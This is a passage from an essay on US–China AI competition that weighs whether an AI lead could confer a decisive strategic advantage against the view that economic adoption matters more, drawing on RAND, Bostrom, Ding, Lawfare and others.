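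Frelinger and Mueller (2026), researchers at RAND, would rather make a lead in AI less useful. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they want the United States to become better at withstanding AI-enabled attacks, whoever develops AGI first. Their approach is much less likely to start a war, but it would not be enough if a lead could be decisive.

### Could a lead be decisive?

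The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014. Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, separates several claims that people who want to race tend to treat as one. One is that it is possible in principle to build AI that confers such an advantage. Another is that the United States could build it soon enough to justify the effort. A third is that racing is the best choice given how China would react.

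He doubts that being much stronger is enough. The United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but failed to get the governments it wanted. However, it held back much of its force in those wars, and a ruthless government with the same advantage might not. These examples therefore show the limits of power mainly for states that are unwilling to win by any means.

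The American atomic monopoly did not give Truman a decisive advantage either, because he had too few bombs. Nuclear weapons are now the main obstacle to anyone else gaining such an advantage. A state with superintelligence would have to prevent any retaliation by its rivals, since even a few surviving warheads could destroy its cities. Generous and colleagues think the United States could probably always keep some way to strike back by preparing many different weapons, including designs it never deployed that do not share the weaknesses of its present forces. They admit that these preparations might set off an arms race.

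Whether rivals could respond therefore depends largely on how quickly the lead grows. If AI gave one country decades of military research in a year, its rivals would not have time to prepare new weapons, particularly if changing a warhead still took them ten years. If the lead grew slowly, they would have time. Nobody has shown which is more likely. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why those who expect a rapid lead assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy, allies and everything else that makes a country strong.

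### A contest over adoption

Lewis thinks people should stop talking about an AI arms race, and notes that nobody talked about an "internet arms race" 25 years ago. He argues that AI is a software tool and that companies compete over it for profit. He thinks the country that is best at creating and adapting to new technology will probably do better economically but won't rule the world.

In Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), Jeffrey Ding similarly argues from the history of Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan that spreading a technology through an economy matters more than inventing it. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) suggests that China may already be years ahead in this, because it has put AI into factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* adds that benchmark leads shift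 from month to month and bring no lasting advantage.

On this view, AI competition has no finish line. Lawfare argues that a country could "win" only by conquering a peaceful competitor, and that knowledge leaks to rivals anyway. A government that accepted this would worry less about the next rival developer like DeepSeek and more about whether its own hospitals and factories were using the models they already had.

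The view has two weaknesses. First, some abilities matter before they are widely adopted. Electricity did little for a country until factory owners rebuilt their plants around it, but a few engineers with Mythos could find dangerous flaws in other people's software overnight. Lewis overlooks this in describing AI as a tool that is "not easily made lethal". Second, none of the technologies in Ding's history could do the research needed to improve itself. If AI can, a small lead might grow before adoption starts to matter.

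No country's lead in AI has visibly compounded so far. In the spring Amodei put Chinese models six to twelve months behind Mythos, and in November he still thought American companies were rarely further ahead than that, although AI was by then speeding up their research. Half a year is a short time to judge by, but a compounding lead should eventually begin to widen.
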